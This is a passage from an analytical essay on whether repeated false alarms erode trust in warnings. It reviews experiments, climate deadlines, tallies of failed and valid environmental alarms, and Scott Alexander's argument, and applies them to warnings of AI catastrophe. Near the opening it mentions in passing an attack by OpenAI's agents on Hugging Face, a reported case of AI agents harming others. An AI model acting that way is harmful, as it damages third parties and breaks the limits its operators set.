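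People can also see when weather forecasters are right. Even with a false alarm ratio of 75 percent, one tornado warning in four is correct, and everyone knows that tornadoes are real. Nobody has lived through a global catastrophe caused by AI. Smaller harms, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, might act as close calls, but only for people who already think the small and large harms have the same cause. Climate is closer to weather because people experience heat waves and floods, although they can't judge from a single flood whether a forecast for 2100 is right.

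The most important difference may be how much people must do in response. Going down to the basement, like the villagers' run up the hill, takes so little time that it stays worthwhile even if the false alarm ratio rises from 75 to 90 percent. Cutting a country's emissions or banning more capable AI models requires far greater sacrifices, which people must make together. Someone whose estimate of a danger fell from 25 to 10 percent might still go to the basement but stop supporting a ban. So even if people keep taking shelter after many false tornado warnings, they may be less willing to heed warnings that require such sacrifices.

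## When does a false alarm cost a warner trust?

Researchers who study real tornadoes can't control which counties get false alarms, so they can't be sure that false alarms caused the differences they find. In a laboratory, researchers can choose how often a warning proves false, whether it comes with a probability, and whether anyone explains the error. These experiments suggest that frequent false alarms modestly reduce trust, and that people who trust a warning more aren't always more likely to follow it.

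### Cancelled electric shocks

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, described a long series of experiments on threats that came to nothing. He told participants to expect an electric shock within a few minutes, cancelled it before the time was up, and then announced another. He measured signs of fear, such as heart rate, during both threats and called the drop from the first to the second the false alarm effect.

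In some versions people could also protect themselves. One design gave them three successive warnings over three minutes and let them act at any time before the shock. Breznitz found that most who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. A late cancellation therefore wastes the effort of the people who respond fastest, whose trust a warner has most reason to keep.

Breznitz concluded that a few false alarms are enough to leave people less prepared for a real danger. He saw this as a kind of learning, since a false alarm can weaken the response only of people who pay attention to it. He also pointed out that an enemy can exploit this by deliberately causing false alarms.

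However, fear is an imperfect measure of belief. A second threat may be less frightening simply because it is familiar, even to someone who fully expects the shock. And in Carnation, Washington, Collienne Becker still panicked at the sound of the dam siren after she had stopped trusting it.

### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, measured trust and behavior separately. The fullest account of the experiment is by LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington. He recruited 388 psychology students, most of them about 19 years old, and analyzed the results of 354. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights:

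1. The student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature.
2. A computer program advised salting the roads or leaving them alone.
3. The student decided. Salting took $1,000 from the company's imaginary budget. Not salting was free, but if the temperature fell to freezing the company lost $5,000.
4. At intervals, the student rated how much he or she trusted the forecasts, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely").

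Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent, which is $1,000 divided by $5,000. The same rule applies to Aesop's villagers deciding when to run up the hill.

LeClerc varied the number of false alarms by changing how likely freezing had to be before the program advised salting. The threshold was 10 percent for some students and 20, 30 or 40 percent for others. A control group got no advice. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

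| Program advised salting at | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Average trust | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares students' choices with those of the control group. A score of 1.00 means students followed the advice no more often than people who had never seen it.

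Trust was lowest where false alarms were most common. The top and bottom rows differ by 0.43 points on the six-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. But trust was low in every group. The control group, which received no advice, averaged 2.37, and students in the most alarmist program were about as distrustful.

Students whose program gave the fewest false alarms rated it highest for trust, but its advice had no influence on what they did. The program had failed to warn them of 11 of the 18 freezes, and LeClerc suspected that these misses had discouraged them from following its advice. They were right not to rely on it, because it recommended salt far too rarely. A forecaster who warns less often to protect a reputation could likewise gain some trust but lose influence.

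Even the best program in the experiment was wrong more often than right when it recommended salt, so the results do not show what happens when false alarms are rare. The students were also playing with imaginary money for a small cash prize. Some evidence comes from a more serious setting. In 2003 Barbara Kahn and Mary Frances Luce asked mammography patients to imagine a test result that wrongly indicated cancer. These patients expressed less trust than patients who imagined an accurate result, and were more likely to say they would delay their next test.

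Unreliable alarms also lead people to respond only some of the time. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, tested 138 students and found that about 90 percent of them responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. If a quarter of tornado warnings were real, someone who responded this way would shelter for about one in four, and could easily fail to shelter for a real one.

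### Does it help to give a probability?

Some of LeClerc's students were shown the chance of freezing along with the advice. Among those whose program used the correct 20 percent threshold, this raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Their decisions improved even more, with expected losses falling from about $1,050 a night to $991, or about 0.9 standard deviations. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but with only 77 students in the two groups, that difference could be due to chance. The estimate across all four thresholds is more reliable, and there trust rose by 0.25 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

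These gains started from a poor level. A student who salted every night would have lost exactly $1,000 a night. Students with advice alone lost more than that on average, and students with advice and probabilities lost about the same.

LeClerc also compared the programs with 20 and 30 percent thresholds, without probabilities, and found no significant difference in trust, compliance or decisions. He concluded that adding a probability works much better than reducing false alarms. The comparison is not quite fair, because changing the threshold cut the false alarm ratio by only four percentage points, and a larger cut might have made a difference.

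The press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) said that the public is more likely to trust and comply with warnings that include a probability. The experiment supports this only for students making repeated decisions with immediate feedback.

Stating a probability can also make people less likely to take precautions when the danger is unlikely but severe. In LeClerc's earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 17 percent. When the chance was between about 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Apparently they thought a one-in-five chance was too small to act on. Many warnings of catastrophe also describe unlikely but severe dangers, including Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than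 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related problem in which the boy gives a low probability each time, but the villagers hear a plain claim that there is a wolf. After the first false alarms they stop coming, and then a wolf eats them all. The post's point is that people should expect many false alarms before an improbable catastrophe. The arithmetic is sound, but the villagers' reaction is invented. LeClerc's students differed slightly from the villagers, because they acted too little in response to the low probability itself, whether or not they had lost trust in its source.

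### Does it help to explain the error?

The usual advice to officials is to tell people what went wrong. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who manage warnings, says that public response usually doesn't fall if people understand why a false alarm happened. But it distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and says that warnings with a high false alarm ratio have become less effective over time.

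Experiments only partly support this advice. LeClerc cites a 2001 study of collision warnings in cars by Nicholas Cotté, Joachim Meyer and Joseph Coughlin, in which drivers tolerated a false alarm better when they could recognize its cause. A driver who hears a beep and sees a parked truck knows what the sensor detected, and can see that the system works even though the warning was mistaken.

A more general explanation did not help in LeClerc's research. Before the false alarm experiment, he told some students how the program produced its advice and that following it would benefit them in the long run, but they ignored the advice anyway. On average, students followed the program's advice for three nights before giving up, in a game where almost 60 percent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. A later experiment with a similar game also found little evidence that explaining the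 basis of a recommendation could replace giving the probability.

People also have to believe the correction. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. Researchers tracked the anxiety people expressed on Twitter, and according to UCI News, it stayed high even after the agency and a member of Congress tweeted that the alarm was false, and some people did not know whether to believe those tweets. The research did not measure how people would respond to the next alert, but it shows why an agency that has just made a serious mistake may struggle to explain it.

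Later accuracy may not repair the damage either, though the evidence comes from errors in temperature forecasts rather than false alarms. In another of LeClerc's experiments, students saw 120 forecasts, half with large errors and half with small ones. When the bad forecasts came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved.

### Scientists who are uncertain or wrong

Climate warnings, unlike road forecasts, can't be checked the next morning. LeClerc tested whether admitting uncertainty still helps. Through a weather blog, he showed 784 people projections that temperatures would rise by 3°F and sea level by 6 inches. Half also saw ranges, such as a 90 percent chance that warming would be between 2°F and 4°F. On the six-point scale, ranges raised trust in the temperature projection from 3.62 to 3.82 and trust in the sea level projection from 3.52 to 3.77.

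These effects are small, between about 0.15 and 0.2 standard deviations, and 93 percent of the blog's readers already expected warming. Still, trust did not fall, which is some evidence against scientists' fear that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility.

In a nationally representative sample of Americans, Lauren Howe and colleagues found in 2019 that giving both the best and worst cases for sea level rise increased trust in scientists, but giving only the worst case did not. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could calculate the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. People seem to prefer uncertainty with stated limits, which warnings about AI rarely include.

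None of those participants saw a projection fail. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner came closer to testing that with five survey experiments about COVID-19, involving more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty of projections could win more support for policy at first, but when scientists later reversed a projection, that gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. This is fairly direct evidence that overconfidence can reduce trust, although a pandemic forecast that changes within weeks is very different from a famine forecast that fails over two decades.

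Admitting a mistake appears to preserve more trust than defending it. In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues surveyed nearly 4,800 American adults about hypothetical scientists whose findings other researchers had tried to reproduce. People judged the scientists more by how they responded to the new evidence than by whether the original result was true. In 2021 Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues likewise found that researchers seemed more trustworthy if they criticized their own work and promised to do better. By this standard Ehrlich damaged his credibility both with the forecast and by later denying that he had made any predictions. But an error in an academic study harms few readers, and people might be less forgiving of someone who had frightened them.

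### Do climate deadlines invite disbelief?

In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent by 2030. Politicians and activists turned this into the claim that the world had 12 years left. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, a 2019 commentary by Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, objected to this way of speaking. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, quotes a passage saying that a deadline may "incite cynical, cry-wolf responses and undermine the credibility of climate science" when the expected disaster does not happen. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to take responsibility for its report and publicly challenge the deadline.

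Dierickx replied that it made little sense to single out the date, since climate politics already revolves around a temperature target. The HotWhopper blog post *Don't kill climate deadlines* (2019) explained that staying below 1.5°C requires cutting emissions by certain dates, and that anyone willing to accept more warming can move those dates but would face more damage. The post also called opponents of deadlines "climate action delayers," which doesn't answer researchers who were worried about the credibility of climate science.

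HotWhopper is right that a temperature target implies a timetable. Asayama and colleagues also have a point, but theirs is a prediction about how the public would react when the timetable ran out. People often mistake a deadline for action for the date of a disaster, as Greta Thunberg's critics did with her five-year deadline.

In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in Nature called "Three years to safeguard our climate." They wrote that if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable." Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when the three years were up. Emissions fell during the pandemic and then rose to new records. The 1.5°C goal is now nearly out of reach, so the warning was largely right about it. But nothing dramatic happened when the deadline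 passed in June 2020, and anyone who had expected a disaster that month would have counted the warning as a false alarm.

The cry-wolf argument against deadlines is plausible, but Asayama and colleagues argued for it without testing it. A test would have to measure people's trust in climate scientists before and after a well-known deadline expired, and compare those who had heard of the deadline with those who had not. It would also have to check what people thought was supposed to happen on that date.

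### One warner or a whole field?

In LeClerc's game a single program gave all the advice, so students who lost trust had only one source to distrust. Ehrlich's failed predictions would count against Jacob Coxon only if distrust of Ehrlich extended to Coxon.

Widespread failures in a field can lower trust in the whole field. In 2020 Tobias Wingen and colleagues told people that many findings in psychology do not hold up when other researchers repeat the studies, and people who heard this trusted psychology less. Trust did not clearly recover when the researchers explained the reasons, described reforms or said that results had since become more reliable, though they allowed that larger samples might reveal small benefits. Hearing about the record of a whole field, as these participants did, is different from hearing about one bad forecaster.

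Iben Browning, a business consultant, made news in 1990 by predicting a fifty-fifty chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around December 3. The sociologist John Farley, who surveyed residents before and after the date, described a mixture of preparation and panic. The earthquake did not occur, but the Encyclopedia of Arkansas credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them.

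That is a local historian's judgment rather than a measurement, and much of the preparation may have happened before the prediction failed. Browning is also an easy case. Nearly all seismologists had rejected his forecast in advance, so the public could blame him and go on trusting them. It was harder for the public to separate Ehrlich from his scientific colleagues, because many of them shared his worry about population even if they had not endorsed his dates.

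Institutions may lose trust over false alarms they did not start. In a book on health scares, the sociologist Allan Mazur says that regulators lose credibility when they act on a warning that turns out to be false, and that this makes it harder for them to deal with the next hazard. He offers this as a reason to identify true warnings early, but does not test it.

None of these researchers measured how hearing about Ehrlich, or about a missed AI forecast, changes people's belief in a later warning. A simple experiment could have some participants read about Ehrlich's failed prediction of famine, some about an AI researcher's failed forecast, and some about an unrelated subject. All would then read Coxon's warning and rate their trust in him, their trust in AI researchers generally, and the chance that he is right. If only the failed AI forecast lowered the ratings, people would be judging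 warners by their field. If the famine story lowered them just as much, people would be counting a failed prediction against anyone who warns of catastrophe, whatever their field.

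## How often do alarms about large risks prove false?

Whether people are right to distrust new warnings depends partly on how often old ones proved false. Several researchers have tried to count, and their lists range from about 5 percent false alarms to 100 percent. Most of the variation comes from how they chose their cases and what they counted as false.

### Forecasts of climate catastrophe

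In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck analyzed 79 forecasts of climate-related catastrophe, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them (61 percent) had passed, and Fischbeck said that all 48 were wrong. The other 31 were not yet due.

That number is less damning than it looks because, as Rode and Fischbeck point out, people can see the outcome of a truly apocalyptic forecast only if it fails. A list compiled in 2019 could not have contained a correct forecast of human extinction, whether the risk had been one in a million or one in three. But survivors would have noticed lesser disasters, such as the collapse of an ecosystem, and the list's forecasts of those also failed.

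In the notes to their data, *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019), Rode and Fischbeck say they gathered statements by public figures from "various online sources and internet search." They give no rule for deciding which statements were apocalyptic enough to include. A search like this tends to find famous failures. It probably also finds too many overconfident forecasts, because Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty had more search results. About 43 percent of their forecasts stated no uncertainty about the date, and that share might be lower in a more complete collection.

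The 79 forecasts are not independent tests either. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon press release, names Paul Ehrlich and Prince Charles as people who failed repeatedly. Prince Charles usually attached a condition. In 2009, for example, he said the world had less than 100 months to change its behavior before it risked catastrophic climate change. This was a deadline for action, like the one in Greta Thunberg's tweet. Rode complains that when a date passed, the prince repeated the warning with a new date. That is a fair reason to discount the prince's dates, but little reason to discount anyone else's.

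The 11 forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it an average of 21 years away. According to the press release, this means the apocalypse is always about 20 years off. But at most 11 of the 48 expired forecasts were made before 2000, so at least 37 of the later ones had deadlines within about 20 years. More than half of the later forecasts were therefore shorter than the average, and a few very distant dates must have raised the average. The averages also combine forecasts by different people, so they can't show that any of them kept moving the date.

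Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, while other forecasters did so in less than half of theirs. Together with the overall figure, these percentages imply that scientists made at least a fifth of the forecasts, so activists and politicians don't deserve all the blame. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may prefer other voices because they dislike uncertainty rather than science. They advise scientists to make smaller, more frequent forecasts that people can check.

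### Twenty-six alarms and no successes

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers who reject the alarm over global warming, compared it with a wider set of cases. For *The Global Warming Alarm*, they searched the literature and asked experts to suggest similar alarms from the past. They collected 71 suggestions and kept the 26 that met three conditions:

1. People forecast a human catastrophe from the effects of human activity on the physical environment.
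2. Experts, politicians and the media endorsed the alarm.
3. Someone called for strong action.

They reported that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Their method forecasts the outcome of a new case by applying a fixed rule to the outcomes of the old ones, so it predicted that the global warming alarm would also prove false.

On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed." The list of 26 alarms gives good reason to agree, because it includes lead in petrol, asbestos and the ozone hole. Lead damaged children's brains and asbestos has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Somebody may well have exaggerated these dangers, but 26 failures out of 26 is no reason to ignore the next hazard if an exaggerated forecast of a real and deadly hazard counts as a failure.

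### The 88 alleged false positives

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested an objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a possible serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say the principle produces many regulatory false positives, or rules against hazards that later prove absent or negligible. The study started from the critics' own examples.

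The researchers searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. Most came from a few books, including one by Steven Milloy, who later helped to compile the 2019 list of failed environmental predictions. They accepted a case only if it met two conditions:

1. Regulators suspected that an activity was risky and took measures against it.
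2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence," a probability of 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

To apply the second condition, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for those by national agencies, and then for articles in scientific journals. Only four of the 88 cases passed. In 2013 two of the researchers, Hansen and Tickner, updated the work for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The table counts the cases in each category they used.

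| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forests, but it did find damage to some very sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains. Hansen and Tickner considered this limited damage enough to call acid rain a "real risk", although a prediction that forests would die across the country would still have been wrong.

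Critics blame exaggerated fear of accidents for the halt in new American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that radioactive waste and high costs were also good reasons to stop, and that utilities had begun delaying and canceling plants years earlier. Nitrites prevent botulism in bacon and ham but can form chemicals that cause cancer. Banning them would have reduced the cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism, so in 1978 American officials required less nitrite, along with vitamin C or a similar compound that keeps those chemicals from forming.

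The four cases they accepted are all American. Saccharin carried a warning from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but later research found that the mechanism apparently does not matter in people. The Food and Drug Administration stopped approving irradiated food for many years over safety concerns that later reviews did not support. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant extra corn in case the fungus that had ruined the previous year's harvest returned. It did return, but caused much less damage.

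The fourth case is the swine flu of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died, from a virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

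Hansen and Tickner still doubt that Ford's decision was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people another pandemic like the one in 1918 could have killed. This is a reasonable defense of acting early, but one of the government's advisers had suggested a more limited step, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic.

### Is four out of 88 the right count?

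Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of Hansen and colleagues' study but objected that they had called many highly uncertain risks "real." They had called some risks real because nobody knew a safe level of exposure, and others because they treated an ambiguous statistical association as a proven cause. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria.

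Times Beach, Missouri, is a good example in support of Cox's argument. The government bought out the whole town in 1983 after finding dioxin in its soil, and Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk. But in 1991 Vernon Houk, the federal health official who had recommended the evacuation, said he no longer thought it had been necessary.

The definition also leaves out some obvious false alarms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested that the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism, and large studies later found no association. No government restricted the vaccine, so the case is not a *regulatory* false positive. But many British parents refused it. A measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013, with about 1,200 reported cases, mostly affected young people who had missed the vaccine.

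The largest group is the 32 cases still in dispute. A case can't count as a false positive without strong evidence of safety, however weak the evidence of danger, and scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category of "probably not carcinogenic to humans." Some of the disputed cases have since become clearer. In 2024, for example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

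The share of alarms that proved false depends heavily on how the unresolved cases are counted. The four false alarms are 5 percent of all 88 cases, but 13 percent of the 32 that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real or false. If all the disputed cases and all the unregulated alarms also proved false, the share would be 53 percent. That figure is certainly too high, because one of the unregulated alarms concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

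The researchers' sympathies may have influenced these choices. Joel Tickner had co-edited a book on putting the precautionary principle into practice, and in their 2013 chapter he and Hansen credit even the false positives with encouraging innovation. They concede that others might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that readers could try.

Even if they had sorted every case correctly, their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives" (harms that regulators failed to prevent) would not follow, because they examined a list of critics' complaints rather than a sample of regulations. They did show that critics of regulation often cite bad examples. To find out how often precaution is unnecessary, someone would have to take a fair sample of precautionary rules and check what happened to each hazard.

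### Early warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency has also collected missed events, in which people received a warning and did too little about it. They make up all 14 case studies in the first volume of its *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001). Hansen and Tickner report that the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received no suitable ones. This is weak evidence that such examples are rare, because the result depends on whom the editors asked and what they considered suitable.

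The second volume covers leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts at a 1925 meeting in the United States warned that the new fuel would probably damage people's health. Production resumed after a halt of more than nine months, and lead became a standard additive around the world. Countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, notes that from 1976 Americans' average blood lead level fell closely in step with the use of lead in petrol.

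Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. It still records more than 2,000 deaths a year from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

These cases prove that people can dismiss a correct warning for decades, with terrible results. They can't show how often that happens, because the Agency chose cases in which it did. If another inspector in 1898 had warned about a dust that turned out to be harmless and been ignored, no one would have written a case study about it.

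### A list that includes both kinds of case

Mazur's book on health scares comes closest to using a fair sample. Mazur revisited 31 cases from Edward Lawless's list of public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971. Lawless had chosen cases because they were controversial, and the facts of many were still in doubt when his book came out in 1977. Mazur returned to them about 25 years later. They include thalidomide, asbestos and the artificial sweetener cyclamate, according to RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

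That is a false alarm ratio of 42 percent. With only 31 cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from 25 to 60 percent, even if they were a random sample of such controversies. The verdicts are also open to dispute. Mazur counts the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner class it as unresolved.

Mazur also compared the true warnings with the false ones. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that appeared on their own were true more often than those that came during a wave of other scares. The amount of hype a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

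Mazur found these patterns in the same 31 cases, so they need testing on new ones, and there is at least one big exception. Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) as a journalist and a citizen, just after public alarms about cranberries and thalidomide, so both of Mazur's rules would have counted against her. Still, his finding about sources suggests that asking who is giving a warning, and on what evidence, is more useful than asking how often all warnings fail.

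### Warnings that prevented the harm

Anyone counting false alarms has to decide how to classify self-defeating warnings, which look false because people acted on them. Defenders of a failed forecast can always claim that it was self-defeating, but to support the claim they need evidence that the danger was real and that the response was large enough to remove it.

That evidence is strong for the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole had opened over Antarctica, and research flights two years later found the least ozone where reactive chlorine was highest. So scientists had observed the damage and its cause before most countries cut production.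 In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world where production of these gases kept growing by 3 percent a year. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065.

The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is a mixed case. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only scattered failures occurred on New Year's Day. One of them showed that the bug could do serious harm, when a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down syndrome.

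But some of the Y2K effort was probably unnecessary. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States, yet they also had few serious problems. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin argued that many organizations could have waited and repaired their less important systems when something broke. The comparison between countries exaggerates the waste, because the late starters depended less on computers and could use solutions that others had already paid for, but it still suggests that some of the money was wasted. Programmers fixed a real fault in the systems of banks and power companies, while the popular fear of planes falling from the sky was mostly a false alarm, so a list of past alarms would need separate entries for the two.

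### Old fears about technology

At a New York Times conference in 2024, the investor Sarah Guo dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe by saying that everything from trains to electricity was once "considered the end of the world." The actual fears were smaller. Some Victorian doctors thought the shaking of a train could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires because the wires were killing people, and the city had them moved underground.

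The harm feared from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is closer in scale to a catastrophe from AI. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already studied the possibility and published their reasons for ruling it out. No comparable body of work rules out a catastrophe from AI.

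People who worry about AI also argue that no earlier technology scare had similar support from experts. This is true of trains, electricity and the collider, but those are the skeptics' weakest examples. Ehrlich is a stronger one because he had eminent supporters. If AI has no close precedent, the history of other alarms is no reason to feel reassured or to believe the warnings.

It can also be hard to say whether an alarm was false. The blogger algon33, who argued that the "doomers" of the past were often right, cites the prediction that making divorce easier would lead to much more of it. The American divorce rate more than doubled between 1960 and 1980. It has since fallen almost to its 1960 level, partly because fewer people marry, so whether the prediction looks right depends on when one checks. The answer also depends on values, because two people could agree on what happened and still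 disagree about whether the warning was a false alarm. algon33 admits that people in the past would probably find our lives impoverished in many ways.

### Why there is no general failure rate

The table puts the lists side by side.

| List | How cases got in | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Rode and Fischbeck | Public forecasts of climate catastrophe found online | 48 of 48 expired |
| Green and Armstrong | Alarms that experts and the authors considered similar to global warming | 26 of 26 |
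| Mazur | Public controversies over technology | 13 of 31 |
| Hansen and Tickner | Rules and scares that critics called unnecessary | 4 of 88 |
| European Environment Agency, first volume | Warnings that people ignored and that proved right | 0 of 14 |

Apart from Mazur, each of these researchers set out to find or examine one kind of case. Some alarms appear on more than one list, with opposite verdicts. Green and Armstrong count the ozone hole as a failed alarm, Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk, and the Agency counts it as an early warning that governments were slow to heed. Averaging the five results would be meaningless, because the average would depend on how many people had made each kind of list.

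A better count would have to begin before anyone knew the outcomes, so it would take several decades to produce results. Researchers could record every warning of a certain kind as it appeared, including the obscure ones, along with what would count as the harm and the date by which it would have to occur. They would need a separate category for harms that people prevented, and a rule for warnings that were right about the danger but wrong about its size or date.

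Mazur's 42 percent would still be a poor guide to warnings about climate or AI. His cases were mostly American disputes over products and pollutants, where doctors could eventually count the people who became ill. Hardly any of the 88 alleged false positives threatened the whole world either. The two that most clearly did, global warming and the loss of the ozone layer, are among the 28 that Hansen and Tickner judged to be real risks.

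## Should earlier failures lower our belief in a new warning?

Nobody has a trustworthy failure rate for alarms in general, so people who argue from failed predictions usually offer one or two examples. In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander tried to work out why anyone finds such examples convincing. People kept telling him that someone had once worried about coffee, overpopulation or global cooling and nothing had happened, so nothing would happen with AI. When he replied that people had also worried about things that did happen, they always seemed surprised. To show the gap in the logic, he invented a parallel argument that AI is a kind of fish because a foolish person once wrongly thought that halibut were not fish.

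Alexander then looked for a better argument behind the coffee comparison and tried three readings of it.

The coffee scare shows that frightened people can be mistaken, which refutes anyone who is certain that AI will be a catastrophe. But few people claim to be certain, and a single case barely changes any other estimate because it doesn't show how often such fears are wrong.

Alexander also considered that the example might work by reminding listeners of similar cases. Mentioning coffee reminds them of needless panics, such as those over marijuana and video games, and they assume that AI is another. Mentioning tobacco or leaded petrol would instead remind them of dangers that people took too lightly. To prefer the first set of examples, you would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander placed that task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and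 "impossible in principle." The lists that researchers have compiled support his view, since their shares of false alarms range from zero to 100 percent.

Finally, Alexander treated the fear of coffee, which came to nothing, as one sample from the history of worry. He compared citing it to claiming that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If someone picked one aspect of the war at random and found Russia ahead, that would be slight evidence of a Russian victory. But if a supporter of Russia went looking for an advantage and chose the tanks, that would be almost no evidence, because Russia was bound to be ahead in something. People who cite coffee have usually gone looking for a failed fear in the same way. Alexander added that even a fair sample would count for little beside direct evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

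He admitted that his own side argues the same way. He had once admired Stuart Russell's point that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Put unkindly, the argument is that one surprising thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of ignored dangers, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl, have the same weakness.

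### Better arguments from his readers

Some of Alexander's readers made a stronger case for the coffee comparison than he had. The best reply was about people who can't judge the technical arguments. Such a person is convinced by every step of a long case that AI will kill everyone, then is equally convinced by a rebuttal of the same length. One of the two must contain a mistake, but the person can't find it. The person does know that many people have predicted the end of the world and it is still here, so the mistake is probably in the argument for the stranger conclusion.

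Doubting a new warning because earlier ones failed is a sensible rule for someone who has only an evening to spend on the question. But it gives only a starting estimate, and anyone able to check the steps in the warning's argument should do so. The rule would also have misled people in 1974, when the warning that spray cans were destroying the ozone layer must have sounded strange.

Another reader thought the argument was about prediction, not disaster. Experts have made wrong predictions, so they are worse at predicting than they think. A catastrophe that nobody foresaw would then also support the argument, because experts missed it, and only a long record of accurate predictions would count against the argument. This version is consistent, but it offers no reassurance about AI, because if nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, nobody can foresee that it will be safe.

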